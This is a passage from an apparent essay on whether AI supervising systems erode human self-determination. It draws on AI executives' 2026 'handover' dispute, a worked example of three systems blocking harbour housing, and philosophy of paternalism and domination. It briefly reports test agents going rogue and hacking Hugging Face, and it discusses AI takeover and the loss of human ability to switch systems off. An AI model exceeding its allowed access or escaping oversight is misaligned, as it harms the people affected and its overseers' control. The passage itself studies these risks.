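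Regulators are also slow to require such machines. In November 2026 NHTSA moved to delay its deadline for tougher automatic emergency braking by two years, to September 2031, because the technology "has not progressed as much as expected", according to Land Line's *NHTSA: Automatic emergency braking ‘has not progressed’ as expected*. Lorry drivers had complained that their trucks braked for the shadows of bridges. But the agency noted that almost all new cars already have some form of the technology. Carmakers fitted it without waiting for the rule, so slow regulation only partly limits the spread of these systems. It has mattered more where customers did not want the device.

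The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the broadest case against steps 3 and 4 in "AI as Normal Technology" (2025). They expect AI to change society profoundly but over decades, as electricity did, because organisations have to rearrange their work around a new technology before it is much use to them. They think adoption is slowest where errors are dangerous. They cite a program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals and swamped doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly detecting what the doctor already suspected.

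Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish what a system is capable of from the power people give it. They expect more and more human work to consist of controlling AI, with methods engineers already use, such as audits, circuit breakers and giving each program only the permissions it needs. Their argument is about how quickly organisations hand over authority, so much faster progress in AI would not by itself refute it. Auto GCAS supports their argument, because the Air Force waited about twenty years to use a system that already worked.

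The reply is weaker against Bainbridge's point about skills. If controlling AI becomes most people's job, they will need the skills that automation erodes, and somebody will have to pay for them to practise. The reply also applies best to hospitals, power stations and other places where errors attract news coverage and a regulator has to approve each change. Control of a bath tap isn't regulated that way, so a household robot could take it over through an ordinary software update, and the mother might not find out until she tried to run a hot bath.

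## Whether many safety tasks add up to governing

Step 5 of the argument, aggregation, is that enough devices with small authorities, such as a car, a breaker, a pump or a robot that controls a bath tap, would together control a civilisation, although none does alone. In November 2026 the heads of several AI companies argued in public about a similar idea, though most had in mind superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than any human, rather than many modest devices.

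### The dispute of November 2026

Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for the news site Axios that a common view inside Anthropic was that humanity should give up some decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Her unnamed sources described a consensus among some employees that people will hand over authority, and in many cases should. By her account, they reason that once AI can prevent disasters better than any person, or keep people from harming themselves, refusing it control becomes irrational or even unethical. Proponents point to self-driving cars, and say that people should drive far less, if at all, once the cars are safer. They are recommending expansion, which is step 3 of the argument.

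Mills set this view against remarks by Anthropic's rivals. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote on X on 22 November that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". His post came shortly after a mathematician at Anthropic, working with Claude, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* quotes more of the post, in which Wang says that AI could give everyone more agency, but probably only if the whole industry leaves its "default path". Earlier that month, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said he wanted people "to have the agency over the future". According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*, he said that if curing cancer meant losing all control and voice, that was "a terrible sales pitch".

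Nobody knows how many people hold the view that Mills describes. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told her it was "an extraordinarily common view in AI safety circles", but said that not everyone who holds it thinks it good. He had made the same distinction in an October lecture, reported in The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), where he said the agreement is that AI will inevitably displace humans from running society. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes an employee of a large AI lab who expected AI to rule everyone and hoped it would be benevolent. He did not prefer this outcome, but thought it much better than everybody dying. Williams (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* that Teslo has also estimated that 30 to 40 percent of the AI safety community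 supports a handover. The estimate is probably rough, because Teslo had moved to San Francisco only three weeks before she wrote her piece.

Some of these sources also compete with Anthropic. In *Being Against Handoverism*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz interprets the phrase "top AI executives" in the Axios article as largely signalling a position that often comes from OpenAI. He also reports that Jan Leike, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, has rejected the supposed consensus.

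Dario Amodei answered on the day the article appeared, in a post that NDTV Profit printed in full. He called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that defenders of autocracy have claimed for millennia that it produces better and faster decisions than democracy. Even if they were right, he argued, people should not give up "legitimacy or self-determination" to be safer or better organised. He thinks the same argument applies word for word to government by AI.

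He then says that AI is not "running the world" when it drives a car, designs a cancer drug or writes a whole program. He expects AI to save many lives by doing such tasks, but he would consider limits where AI builds its own successors with too little supervision, and where people lose jobs faster than they can adapt. He adds that people may prefer to do some things themselves, even if AI does them better.

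Amodei accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control while selling much the same products. *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Mustafa Suleyman, who runs AI at Microsoft, took Amodei's side on this. Axios stood by its report. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, suggests that the executives disagree less than their rhetoric implies. This seems right, since they all say that people should govern while building systems that take over more and more tasks.

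### Driving a car and running the world

Amodei's distinction is clear for one self-driving car, which does not run the world, but it gets harder to apply when the tasks are numerous and lives depend on them. In a February 2026 interview with The New York Times, he said of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over" to AI, and that society would need time to adapt. But as Mills also reports, he expects people to want to "stay in charge" in many cases, including some where they would decide worse than AI. His November post defended another old remark that Mills had cited, about autonomous weapons, but did not mention the one about safety-critical cases.

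Amodei's February remark and November post are consistent if "life-critical cases" means tasks such as emergency braking. But in November he went by the kind of decision, keeping political ones for people, while in February he went by what was at stake. Many government decisions are both political and life-critical, such as when to evacuate a valley, whether to close schools in an epidemic, and which town keeps its emergency department. Going by the stakes alone would give these decisions to machines. Amodei would presumably leave them with voters, but that isn't clear from the February remark alone.

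Williams does not believe Amodei's denial and thinks it is reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supports a handover. Mowshowitz finds the denial consistent with Amodei's other public statements. Step 5 does not depend on which of them is right, because if enough tasks add up to governing, a company can sincerely promise to automate only tasks and still help to automate government. In the essay version of his lecture, OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, Ball warns that people might make wise decisions at every step and still end up with an outcome they don't want.

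### What a safety limit decides

A safety limit contains a judgement about how much people should give up to avoid a danger. Suppose a traffic system can close a mountain road in snow, which delays 10,000 drivers by half an hour each, or 5,000 hours in all. A rule that closes the road whenever the chance of a death there is above 1 in 100 equates one death with 500,000 hours of delay, or about 57 years. If the threshold is 1 in 1,000, the figure is 570 years. Transport ministries publish the value they place on preventing a death, in money, and politicians can argue about it, but a traffic system might contain such a value without anyone having written it down.

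Limits also shift risk and money from some people to others. A dam controller that holds back water to protect a town may flood the farms upstream. When the grid runs short of power, someone has to be cut off first. If a grid controller will not connect new buildings in one district, land there loses value and land elsewhere gains it. Much of what governments do is decide who bears risks, who pays and who may do what.

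Outside safety, software already makes similar decisions about people. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation's *The Fight Over AI Is Really a Fight Over Who Governs* lists programs that rank children's academic promise, price loans, decide who receives care and choose which job applications a human will read. It objects that people did not choose these systems and cannot appeal against them. The claim about appeals is too strong for Europe, where data protection law lets people contest many fully automated decisions. But the decisions do affect one another. A low ranking at school can lead to a worse job, then a more expensive loan, and then fewer choices about where to live. A person may lose much of the control over her life this way, even though each program decided only one thing.

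### Three refusals in one city

A port city's council votes to build 3,000 homes in its old harbour district, where 1,000 households live now. The district is low enough to flood, and one bridge connects it to the rest of the city. The plan needs approval from three supervising systems, each from a different maker.

The grid controller limits new load to 6 megawatts (MW), the most that the harbour's transformers can safely carry. Each new home would draw 1.5 kilowatts at the winter peak, so the limit allows 4,000 new homes. The city gets two hours' warning of a flood, so the traffic system registers only as many cars as could leave over the bridge in that time. The bridge carries 1,500 cars an hour and each household has one car, which limits the harbour to 3,000 households. The hospital scheduler, which assigns ambulance crews, will station one at the harbour only if there are at least three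 emergency calls a day, since with fewer calls the crew would save more lives elsewhere. A thousand households make about one call a day, so the harbour would need about 3,000 households to get a crew, and the city allows no new homes without one nearby.

One of the council's four plans adds a tram, which would halve the number of cars the new residents own but draw another 4 MW.

| Plan | Grid controller | Traffic system | Hospital scheduler |
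|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 homes at the harbour | Accepts (4.5 MW) | Refuses (2 h 40 min to empty the district) | Accepts (4 calls a day) |
| 3,000 homes at the harbour and a tram | Refuses (8.5 MW) | Accepts (1 h 40 min) | Accepts (4 calls a day) |
| 1,500 homes at the harbour | Accepts (2.25 MW) | Accepts (1 h 40 min) | Refuses (2.5 calls a day) |
| 3,000 homes on a hill outside the city | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |

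Each system has refused one plan and accepted the other three, and an engineer could defend every refusal. The homes go on the hill, although the council had voted for the harbour and none of the systems has a rule against living there. The hill's owners get rich, the harbour school closes for lack of children, and families who would have rented near the docks live an hour from work.

The council could still have its harbour district if it built exactly 2,000 homes there and no tram. The district would then take exactly two hours to empty and produce exactly three calls a day, which all three systems would accept. The traffic system would reject 2,001 homes and the hospital scheduler would reject 1,999, so the limits determine the exact number of homes. If someone then lowered the evacuation limit by five minutes, no harbour plan would pass at any size, with or without the tram.

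Something similar has happened without AI. In 2022 London's city government warned that new housing in three western boroughs might have to wait until the mid-2030s for a grid connection, partly because data centres had taken much of the spare capacity. Nobody had decided as housing policy that west London should stop growing. The network operators later agreed to connect smaller projects sooner, so people could still renegotiate the limit. Renegotiating would be harder in the harbour city, where changing one limit may not help unless somebody also checks the other two.

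### If the systems share a model

The three systems in the example judge separately. In practice, many supervising systems may run on the same few AI models, since three companies already supplied most of the language model access that businesses paid for in 2025. Sharing models may make things worse for the people being supervised, depending on whether a person needs permission from every system or only one.

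If three systems each wrongly refuse 10 percent of reasonable requests, and their errors are independent, 27 percent of those requests will meet at least one refusal (1 − 0.9³). If the systems always make the same errors, only 10 percent will. The harbour council needs all three to accept, so it would be better off with a shared model. A loan applicant needs only one bank to accept. If five banks each wrongly refuse 10 percent of applicants independently, all five will turn her down about one time in 100,000. If they use the same model and it gives the same answer each time she applies, all five will turn her down one time in 10.

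Losing alternatives matters more for step 5, because someone who can go elsewhere is not under a system's control. Real models fall between the two extremes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that, on one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. The errors of the more accurate models were highly correlated even when the models came from different companies. A bank or a carmaker would add its own data and rules to a model, so its decisions might differ more than these results suggest. Still, buying from a rival supplier may give people less of an alternative than they expect.

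### Why the parts might not make a government

The harbour city's systems have no common aim. None of them was trying to put the homes on the hill, and none would have acted to stop the council from finding the 2,000-home plan. A government that opposed housing at the harbour would have blocked it, but the systems' limits are fixed, so people can look for ways round them. The council has lost much of its choice, but no machine has gained it, so "governing" is a poor word for what has happened. Step 5 is much easier to defend as a claim that people would lose control than as a claim that machines would have it.

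General AI models might work together in ways that fixed limits cannot. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI test agents went rogue and hacked parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to The Harvard Crimson. But those agents came from one company. A grid controller and a hospital scheduler from different makers would have less opportunity to work together, and no obvious reason to.

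Supervising systems also belong to rival companies and rival states. Drivers whose cars refuse too much can buy from another maker, and the Chinese government will not let an American company decide who gets electricity in Shanghai. A single centre of command is therefore unlikely, whereas in Asimov's story one world government had all the Machines. Rivalry protects people less when they depend on a local monopoly, as the harbour does for its power and ambulances. Rivals may also set the same limits without agreeing to, because they deal with the same insurers. Mowshowitz quotes an OpenAI employee, who posts as roon and thinks that organisations end up handing more of their work to AI whatever their original goals, because those that do so succeed. That is one person's impression, and it concerns handing over work rather than letting machines overrule people.

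A better reason to doubt step 5 is that, in a democracy, elected bodies set many of the limits. The two-hour evacuation rule may come from a national flood law. If so, a parliament has overruled the council, as often happens, and voters can replace the parliament. This objection holds as long as the legislators chose the number and had some idea of its effects. It gets weaker as the limits multiply, because legislators who can debate a speed limit can't debate thousands of assumptions about brakes, wet roads and what pedestrians might do. They also tend to legislate for one sector at a time, so nobody votes on how the rules for power, traffic and health will work together. In the harbour city, for example, no law sets the number of new homes in the district at 2,000.

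### The people who write the limits

The people who own and regulate the machines, rather than the machines themselves, may be the ones in control. Fortune (2026) describes a long-standing fear of "industrial capture", in which a few companies working closely with governments control powerful AI, and its safety depends on their incentives and rivalries. In 2023 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio called control by a few companies the "number two problem" with AI, after the threat to human existence. Ball also accepts that a few people might end up with extraordinary power over everyone else.

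AI companies keep the final say even when they consult the public. Anthropic and a nonprofit once had about 1,000 Americans help revise Claude's constitution, the document that describes how the model should behave. Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* objects that companies alone decide whether and how to use such advice, and that nobody asked the public whether to build the technology. Amodei told CBS that he could imagine some kind of joint oversight by several democratic governments, but he worries that a single government could abuse AI as easily as a single company.

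Governments can also control companies without passing a law. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* describes how the White House intervened in the release of Anthropic's Mythos model, although it had no specific authority or fixed thresholds for blocking it. Anthropic could in theory have ignored the request, but this would have damaged an already poor relationship. This fits the definition of de facto control well, with a group of officials as the controller. Attempts to prevent an AI takeover could strengthen such groups. The Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI*, a student opinion piece, argues that Ball's own remedies would confine knowledge of AI to a few companies and the state.

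Owners may benefit if people believe that the machines are in charge. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, accuses technology leaders of presenting godlike AI as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can keep everyone safe from it. A company can also avoid blame for a refusal by attributing it to the system. Partly for this reason, the technologist Jaron Lanier insists on a clear line of human responsibility. He says that "society cannot function if no one is accountable for AI" in IT Brief UK's *Goertzel & Lanier clash over AI autonomy & control* (2026).

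We cannot tell from refusals alone whether owners are in control, because the breaker stays open in either case. A better test is what happens when an owner wants a different result. Suppose the head of the harbour city's electricity company tells her staff to raise the limit to 9 MW. She controls the limit if they install another transformer and change the setting, but not if she gives up because they tell her that nobody understands how the setting interacts with forty others. One failed attempt would prove little, since there may be a good engineering reason to refuse her, but many failed attempts over several years would be hard to explain that way.

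Exceptions also help show who is in control. If the harbour's homes have to wait while the owner's data centre gets its connection, someone is using the limits for their own ends. If the owner's car stops at the flood like everyone else's and she can't get that changed, it is harder to call her the ruler. Another test is to compare cities that run the same software under different owners. If the pattern of refusals changes with the owner, then owners are in control, but if it stays the same, they probably aren't. Internal documents would help show whether the people who wrote the limits foresaw the result. If the owner didn't expect the homes to be built on the hill, she influenced the city without directing its development.

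The limited evidence today strongly suggests that owners and regulators can still change or stop automated systems when they want a different result. Boeing rewrote the software that had overpowered its pilots. Congress ended the requirement for the seat-belt device a little over a year after it took effect, and California suspended Cruise's driverless cars in the same month as the accident.

This could change if owners come to depend on their own machines. Claude wrote over 90 percent of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase in September, according to the company's stock market filing, as reported by The Straits Times. People there still decide what Claude should build. In his essay, Ball imagines a company whose AI systems do the research, negotiate the contracts and allocate the capital better than even people assisted by AI can. If human involvement only slows the company down, its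 owners have a strong incentive to leave the decisions to the AI systems. They would still collect the profits, but they might control very little. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, fears that within 5 to 20 years no one will understand finance, politics or science any more. An owner who understood so little could not rule through the limits, since she would not know what they did.

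Ball himself doubts this is happening quickly. He told his Harvard audience that people who held the silent consensus five or ten years ago would have expected AI as capable as today's to cause far more joblessness and disempowerment than it has.

### A case for letting machines run the economy

Some people would welcome machine control of the economy. Edge's *I, For One, Welcome Our Superintelligent Machine Overlords* starts with corporations, which are already powerful nonhuman entities with legal rights and no love for anybody. They have done great damage but also a great deal of good, because they compete to supply what people want and mostly obey the law. Their boards are used to delegating and will delegate more to computers as computers get better at running companies, until machines run the world. Edge expects this to go well because superintelligent machines will cost a lot to build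 and power, so they will have to earn money by serving customers, which they will do better than humans can. People would live much as they do now, but with cheaper goods and more leisure.

An older defence favoured planning over competition. The Polish economist Oskar Lange argued in "The Computer and the Market" (1967) that a computer could solve the equations of a socialist economy in less than a second, making the market's slow adjustment of prices look old-fashioned. The usual objection is Friedrich Hayek's earlier argument that planners could never collect the necessary data, because it is scattered among people who each know their own circumstances. AI systems have far more data than Lange's computer would have had, but they could still miss facts that matter to one household, such as how hot an 86-year-old likes her bath.

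The Edge essay's argument counts against Lange's computer, because it holds that superintelligent machines are much more dangerous in the hands of governments, which make their own laws and compete through taxation, force and war. It considers machine-run companies safe because they need customers and have to follow rules that somebody else enforces. But the essay says only that these companies will be motivated to serve people "at least for a while". Ball worries that, after that, companies without human workers might trade mostly with one another and the market might serve machines' demands more than people's.

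The argument also applies better to a company that sells something than to one that supervises safety. A machine-run company that sells hot water makes money by giving the mother the bath she asks for. The maker of a supervising system mostly fears being sued if she is scalded, so it has little financial reason to raise the temperature limit. A regulator may also be partly responsible for that limit. If the regulator has handed its work to AI too, the mother will be dealing with the government-run machine that the essay warns against as well as the corporate one that it favours.

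## What protection without consent means for self-determination

The mother whose robot runs her a lukewarm bath instead of a hot one is safer, but she has still lost something. Claim 6 of the argument is that a civilisation supervised in this way would have lost its self-determination, even if everyone in it were safer. To test this claim, we need to know what is wrong with stopping people from coming to harm. There are two possible objections, which apply to different machines. One is that nobody should force adults to be safe for their own good. The other is that nobody should have unchecked power over other people, even to protect them.

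### Mill's unsafe bridge

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, people act paternalistically if they interfere with someone's liberty or autonomy without consent, and only because they think it will benefit that person. The bath robot's designer fits this definition if she capped the temperature to protect old people from scalds. If she did it to protect the company from lawsuits, the limit isn't paternalistic, but the mother has even more reason to resent it.

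The classic case against paternalism is John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Mill's harm principle is that society may use force against an adult only to prevent harm to other people. The adult's own good is a reason to argue or plead with him, but not to compel him. Mill exempted children and what he called "backward" societies, which he thought a despot could rightly rule for their own improvement. The second exemption is hard to defend today, and anyone who thinks a superintelligent AI would relate to humanity as Mill thought Britain related to India could use it to justify rule by AI.

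In the last chapter of *On Liberty*, a man is about to cross a bridge that an official knows to be unsafe, and there is no time to warn him. The official may seize him and turn him back without really infringing his liberty, because the man does not want to fall into the river. But if there is only a danger that he will fall, only he can judge whether his reason for crossing is worth the risk, so the official should warn him and let him go, unless he is a child, delirious, or too agitated or absorbed to think.

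On Mill's view, the car at the flooded road may stop once, since the driver may not have noticed the water. After it has shown her the depth and the odds, it should respond to the accelerator again. Under the threshold rule, the car could keep overriding her if the possible loss were large enough, but Mill sets no such threshold for risks that people take only with themselves. Machines work from estimates and are rarely certain, so one that followed Mill could do little more than delay people and inform them.

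Mill had two reasons for trusting people with their own lives. The first was that people usually know their own interests best, so a person's choice is evidence that what he chose is good for him, or at least bearable. A machine that could predict people's satisfaction better than they can would weaken this reason. It would not weaken the second, which was that choosing is part of a good life.

The American philosopher Joel Feinberg developed Mill's exceptions into what he called soft paternalism. He held that the state may stop people from harming themselves only when their conduct is "substantially nonvoluntary", or when temporary intervention is needed to find out whether it is (quoted in Arneson 1980, *Mill versus Paternalism*). In the Stanford Encyclopedia's version of the bridge, the man speaks only Japanese, so the official can't tell him about the damage. A soft paternalist would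 hold him back until somebody could explain, and then let him cross, even if he meant to kill himself. A hard paternalist thinks it may be right to keep holding him.

The difference between errors and chosen risks matches the distinction between weak and strong paternalism. Weak paternalists interfere only with people's means, when those means would defeat their own ends. They would stop a man from jumping out of a window because he believes he will float, or a doctor from typing a dose of 50 instead of 5. Strong paternalists also interfere with ends they consider mistaken. They would make a motorcyclist wear a helmet even if he really prefers the wind in his hair to being safer.

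A machine built on soft paternalism would ask, explain and then obey. But choices can be more or less voluntary, and the designer decides how voluntary a choice must be before the machine obeys it. If the bath robot's software counts the mother's insistence as a sign of confusion, the result is hard paternalism, even if the designer calls it soft. One way to check is to ask what she would have to say or do to get hot water. If nothing would open the valve, the robot isn't testing whether her choice is voluntary.

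### When the danger is to somebody else

Most machines with firm authority today, such as train protection and reactor shutdown systems, mainly protect people other than the person they stop. So does the software that keeps the breaker open in the grid control room. The objection to paternalism doesn't apply to any of these.

The pump restricts a doctor to protect a patient who has accepted the risk, which the Stanford Encyclopedia would call impure paternalism. The car at the flood mostly protects its driver, but it also protects the rescuers who might have to go in after her. Of the four refusals that weekday, only the bath's is purely paternalistic. Machines could therefore control much of what people do without ever acting paternalistically, and anyone who objects to that control needs an argument other than paternalism.

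*On Liberty* argues that harm to others can justify interference but doesn't always. Anyone who does well in a competitive exam harms the losers, for example, but that is no reason to interfere. Mill also thought that a power to prevent wrongdoing is much easier to abuse than a power to punish it, because almost any freedom can be described as making some offence easier. For the sale of poisons, he would have required a warning label and perhaps a register of buyers, but not a doctor's certificate for every purchase. A machine that followed the same approach would warn people and keep a record instead of blocking them.

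Supervising systems prevent offences instead of punishing them, so people lose the chance to break a rule for a good reason. A driver who speeds because her passenger is bleeding to death can explain herself to a court afterwards, but if her car cannot speed, the passenger may die. People have also changed bad laws by breaking them. When Rosa Parks refused to give up her bus seat to a white passenger in Montgomery, Alabama, in 1955, her arrest set off a boycott that lasted more than a year. If the bus had locked its seats by race, she could not have committed the offence, and there would have been no arrest to protest against.

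### The kind master

Philip Pettit's theory of freedom applies to machines that protect other people as well, because it asks who controls a power, regardless of whom the power protects. On his account, one party dominates another if three conditions hold:

1. It is able to interfere with the other.
2. It can do so arbitrarily.
3. The interference would affect choices that the other could otherwise make.

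Interference is arbitrary if nothing forces the powerful party to consider the interests of the people affected, as those people see them. *Digital Domination* (Hamilton, 2025) gives Pettit's standard examples. A slave with a kind master may never experience interference, but he is unfree because the master could interfere at any moment. Interference need not be domination, since an alcoholic may thank a friend for locking up the drinks. For Pettit, freedom requires both open doors and the absence of a doorkeeper who could close one with little consequence for himself.

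In *Friendly AI will still be our master*, Sparrow (2023) uses this theory to argue that a very powerful AI would not be harmless even if it were kind. He begins with a 1970 Life magazine quote from Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, about what might happen once computers got control: "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." Many researchers have since tried to work out how to build an AI that cares about people. Sparrow replies that the pets of kind owners are still pets, because even a dog with the run of the house has it only for as long as its owner allows.

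Sparrow then considers several ways to avoid this problem. The AI might interfere only when this is good for people, but the same is true of a benevolent dictator, whose subjects are free only while he permits it. It might instead ask people what they want and carry out their decisions, as a civil service does. Sparrow sees some merit in this, but he thinks power is compatible with freedom only if it is "hostage to reason". Rulers must justify what they do in terms that people accept, and people who are not convinced must be able to stop them, if necessary by overthrowing them. If a superintelligent AI could outwit every attempt to limit its power, as writers on the subject assume, nobody could overthrow it.

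Sparrow thinks people would be unfree even if the AI were guaranteed never to want to harm them, because it could harm them if it wanted to. He admits that this case pushes republican ideas about liberty to their limits. For people to be free, the AI would have to be incapable of acting against their interests. He doubts that anyone could build such a machine, and if someone did, any mistake in its idea of human interests would be permanent.

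Sparrow's last point uses Pettit's eyeball test, which is whether people can look one another in the eye without fear or deference. People under a superintelligence would have good reason to flatter it, as dogs try to please the owners who feed them. He concludes that anyone who cares about freedom has a strong reason to stop research that might lead to superintelligence, although he allows that there might be circumstances in which people should agree to become its pets.

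Sparrow and Howard also argued that human driving should become illegal. Sparrow's two positions are compatible, because a parliament that banned human driving would be protecting other road users, and voters could reverse the ban. But by his standard, the ban would become domination if people could no longer reverse it.

### Luck's reply

Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, restates Sparrow's argument as three premises and a conclusion:

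1. Freedom is something that people should want.
2. If so, they should also want to live without any power that dominates them.
3. Anyone who wants to live that way should hope that no friendly superintelligent AI ever exists.
4. So people should hope that no such AI ever exists.

Premise 3 depends on the assumption that such an AI could interfere arbitrarily in people's choices. Luck tests this by replacing the AI with God, as the philosopher Richard Swinburne conceives of him. Swinburne's God can do anything, knows everything and is perfectly free. He is therefore perfectly good, because he knows what is best and nothing irrational keeps him from doing it. If Sparrow's argument works, a parallel argument seems to show that we should not want God to exist. Many people would find that hard to accept, including atheists who would be glad if God existed.

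Luck considers four possible differences between God and the AI that would block the parallel. God's perfect goodness doesn't block it, because his subjects still have no control over what he does. God might consult people before acting, but they could not remove him if they disagreed. Sparrow suggested that an AI built to be unable to want to harm people might not be a real agent, but believers think of God as an agent even though he cannot want to do wrong. Finally, people could not look either God or a superintelligence in the eye as an equal. Luck concludes that all Sparrow's reasons apply to God too, so anyone who hopes that God exists has to reject a premise.

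Luck rejects the first, and supports this with two imagined futures. In both, a friendly AI helps humanity become rich and decadent, and people decide to protect their luxury by attacking any alien civilisation that might rival them. In one future, the AI cannot act against human interests, and humanity destroys or dominates all other sentient life. In the other, the AI can act against human interests, and it stops humanity. Luck thinks the second future is clearly better, even though the AI dominates humanity in it.

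Luck infers that people should want "optimal" freedom, which is as much freedom as they can have under a power that interferes only when it is right to. He cites the philosopher Anca Gheaus, who argues that parents should be able to dominate their children because removing that power would deprive children of care and intimacy that matter more. Luck accepts that adults are not vulnerable in the way children are, and uses the example only to show that domination is sometimes permissible. He isn't confident that a friendly AI would be the right kind of agent to have such power, but he claims that if it were, the loss of freedom would not make the AI's existence bad.

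Sparrow could accept the parallel with God. Thomas Nagel, an atheist philosopher, has written that he does not want there to be a God. Sparrow could also reply that people have to decide whether to build the AI, but not whether to build God.

The alien example is harder for him, but it concerns harm to others, which Mill's principle already allows people to prevent. It doesn't justify closing the mother's bath tap, or show that a power to stop atrocities usually has to be beyond human control. Police can stop a murderer and still answer to a court. Luck makes uncontrolled power look necessary only by imagining a crime that all of humanity supports, which leaves no decent person to control the AI.

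To win the exchange, Sparrow has to defend a strong version of premise 1, in which freedom is worth more than almost anything a benevolent AI could do for people. Luck has to explain how people could know that a power they can't control will interfere only for the right reasons. God is good by definition, but somebody would have to establish that a machine is good, and get it right the first time, because they could not take the power back.

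### A machine that people can switch off

Sparrow's case for premise 3 assumes an AI too intelligent for people to stop, and infusion pumps and grid controllers are not that intelligent. If the people subject to a supervising system can contest its decisions, change its limits and switch it off, its power is not arbitrary in Pettit's sense, so it does not dominate them even if it stops them ten times a day.

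Sparks and Jayaram (2022), in *Rule by Automation*, argue that machines could make people freer. Even under a democratic law, a police officer has some discretion over whom to search on "reasonable suspicion", and the authorities often defer to the officer's judgement. The person searched is therefore subject to the officer's will, however decent the officer is. A machine has no will or moods, and flattering it is pointless, so they argue that replacing officials with machines would remove one source of domination.

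Sparks and Jayaram attach three conditions to this: the people's representatives should introduce the system, citizens should be able to contest its decisions, and it should rely only on reasons that everyone could accept. A bank's loan program may meet none of these, in which case it simply carries out the bankers' will. Muldoon and Raekstad (2022), in *Algorithmic domination in the gig economy*, argue similarly that owners and managers can dominate drivers and couriers through the software that directs their work. The bath robot is closer to the loan program than to an ideal public servant, since the mother had no say in its limit and can't appeal.

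Some philosophers think domination can exist without a dominator. Sparks and Jayaram discuss Dorothea Gädeke's example of a mugger in a park in a sexist society. He could overpower anyone, but the law would effectively punish him only for attacking men. For Gädeke, women in this society are dominated because the law gives them a lower standing, even if no mugger ever enters the park. On this view, machines without aims could be part of a system of domination, for instance if their software treated everyone over 80 as incompetent.

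Sparks and Jayaram also admit some unease about being sentenced by a machine, and suggest that it is about blame. People can resent a judge, and the judge can feel their resentment, which gives them a little influence over her. People can criticise a machine, but it makes no sense to resent one, and its designer can often say that he did not foresee their case.

*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) argues that a formal power to override an AI system is not enough unless people can use it in practice. If a system's abilities far exceed those of its overseers, the usual remedy of reforming the institution may not work, because the gap in ability is itself the source of domination.

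The objection from domination therefore depends heavily on lock-in, step 4 of the argument. People who can still withdraw the machines' authority are living under strict rules of their own, but they become unfree once they lose that power, even if the machines and the limits stay the same.

It also matters who can use the switch. Voters may be able to raise the limit on bath water while the mother cannot. Pettit says that, in addition to equal votes, individuals and groups need to be able to contest decisions so that the majority does not dominate them. The mother could lose control of her bath while people collectively still control civilisation.

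Sparrow is less absolute about governments that use AI than about superintelligence. In the abstract of a talk, *Slaves to the algorithms* (Sparrow, 2026), he worries that citizens will be unable to contest decisions whose reasons nobody can follow, which would make those decisions illegitimate and arbitrary. He also worries that heavy reliance on AI could weaken civic virtues and that AI could free governments from fear of revolution. But he thinks people could benefit from AI and keep their liberty if they can challenge its decisions in public, protect their political culture, and avoid uses that give governments too much power.

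### The value of being allowed to err

Even a machine that people control may harm them by preventing their mistakes. Mill thought that people improve their judgement only by using it, and that they use it only when they make choices. He granted that someone who never chose might still be "kept out of harm's way", but doubted that such a person would be worth as much as someone who did. He imagined machines in human form that could build houses, fight battles and try court cases, and thought that replacing even the imperfect men and women of his day with them would be a considerable loss.

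People could lose ordinary prudence in the same way that Bainbridge described industrial operators losing their skills. A young man who has never been able to overspend by 50 dollars will have had no practice at avoiding financial mistakes when he has to judge a mortgage. People could also lose responsibility for their own conduct. A driver whose car can't exceed the speed limit deserves no credit for obeying it, and has no chance to show that other people can trust her.

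People who work in disability care have thought about this for decades. *The Dignity of Risk and the Mentally Retarded* (Perske, 1972), whose title uses the language of its time, reports on a visit to services in Sweden and Denmark. In Stockholm, young people with intellectual disabilities belonged to clubs with college students. To become full members, they had to learn to find their own way to a clubroom in the city centre. On some outings, the leaders arranged to be "called away" so that the members had to manage by themselves.

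Perske also saw people with intellectual disabilities operating heavy presses and saws in ordinary industrial conditions. One foreman taught deaf workers to look for signs that a machine was breaking, because they could not hear it. Some of the homes had spiral staircases on which a careless step could maim or kill. Perske wrote that there can be "a dehumanizing indignity in safety". He approved of the staircases because he thought residents could tell from a building how much other people trusted them.

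He gives no injury figures, so his article cannot show how much harm this freedom caused. He asks only for a "fair and prudent" share of risk that suits each person's abilities. The idea has lasted, and the Institute on Community Integration's *40 Big Ideas* calls the right to be in situations that carry risk a foundation of the self-determination movement in disability services.

Learning can't be the only reason to let people make mistakes. Nobody learns from a mistake that kills them, and the mother, at 86, isn't trying to learn anything when she runs a hot bath. Perske's reason fits her better: removing all risk from people's lives lowers them in the eyes of others. The daughter can run a bath as hot as she likes without having to prove that she is competent.

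### Freedom as a reason for protection

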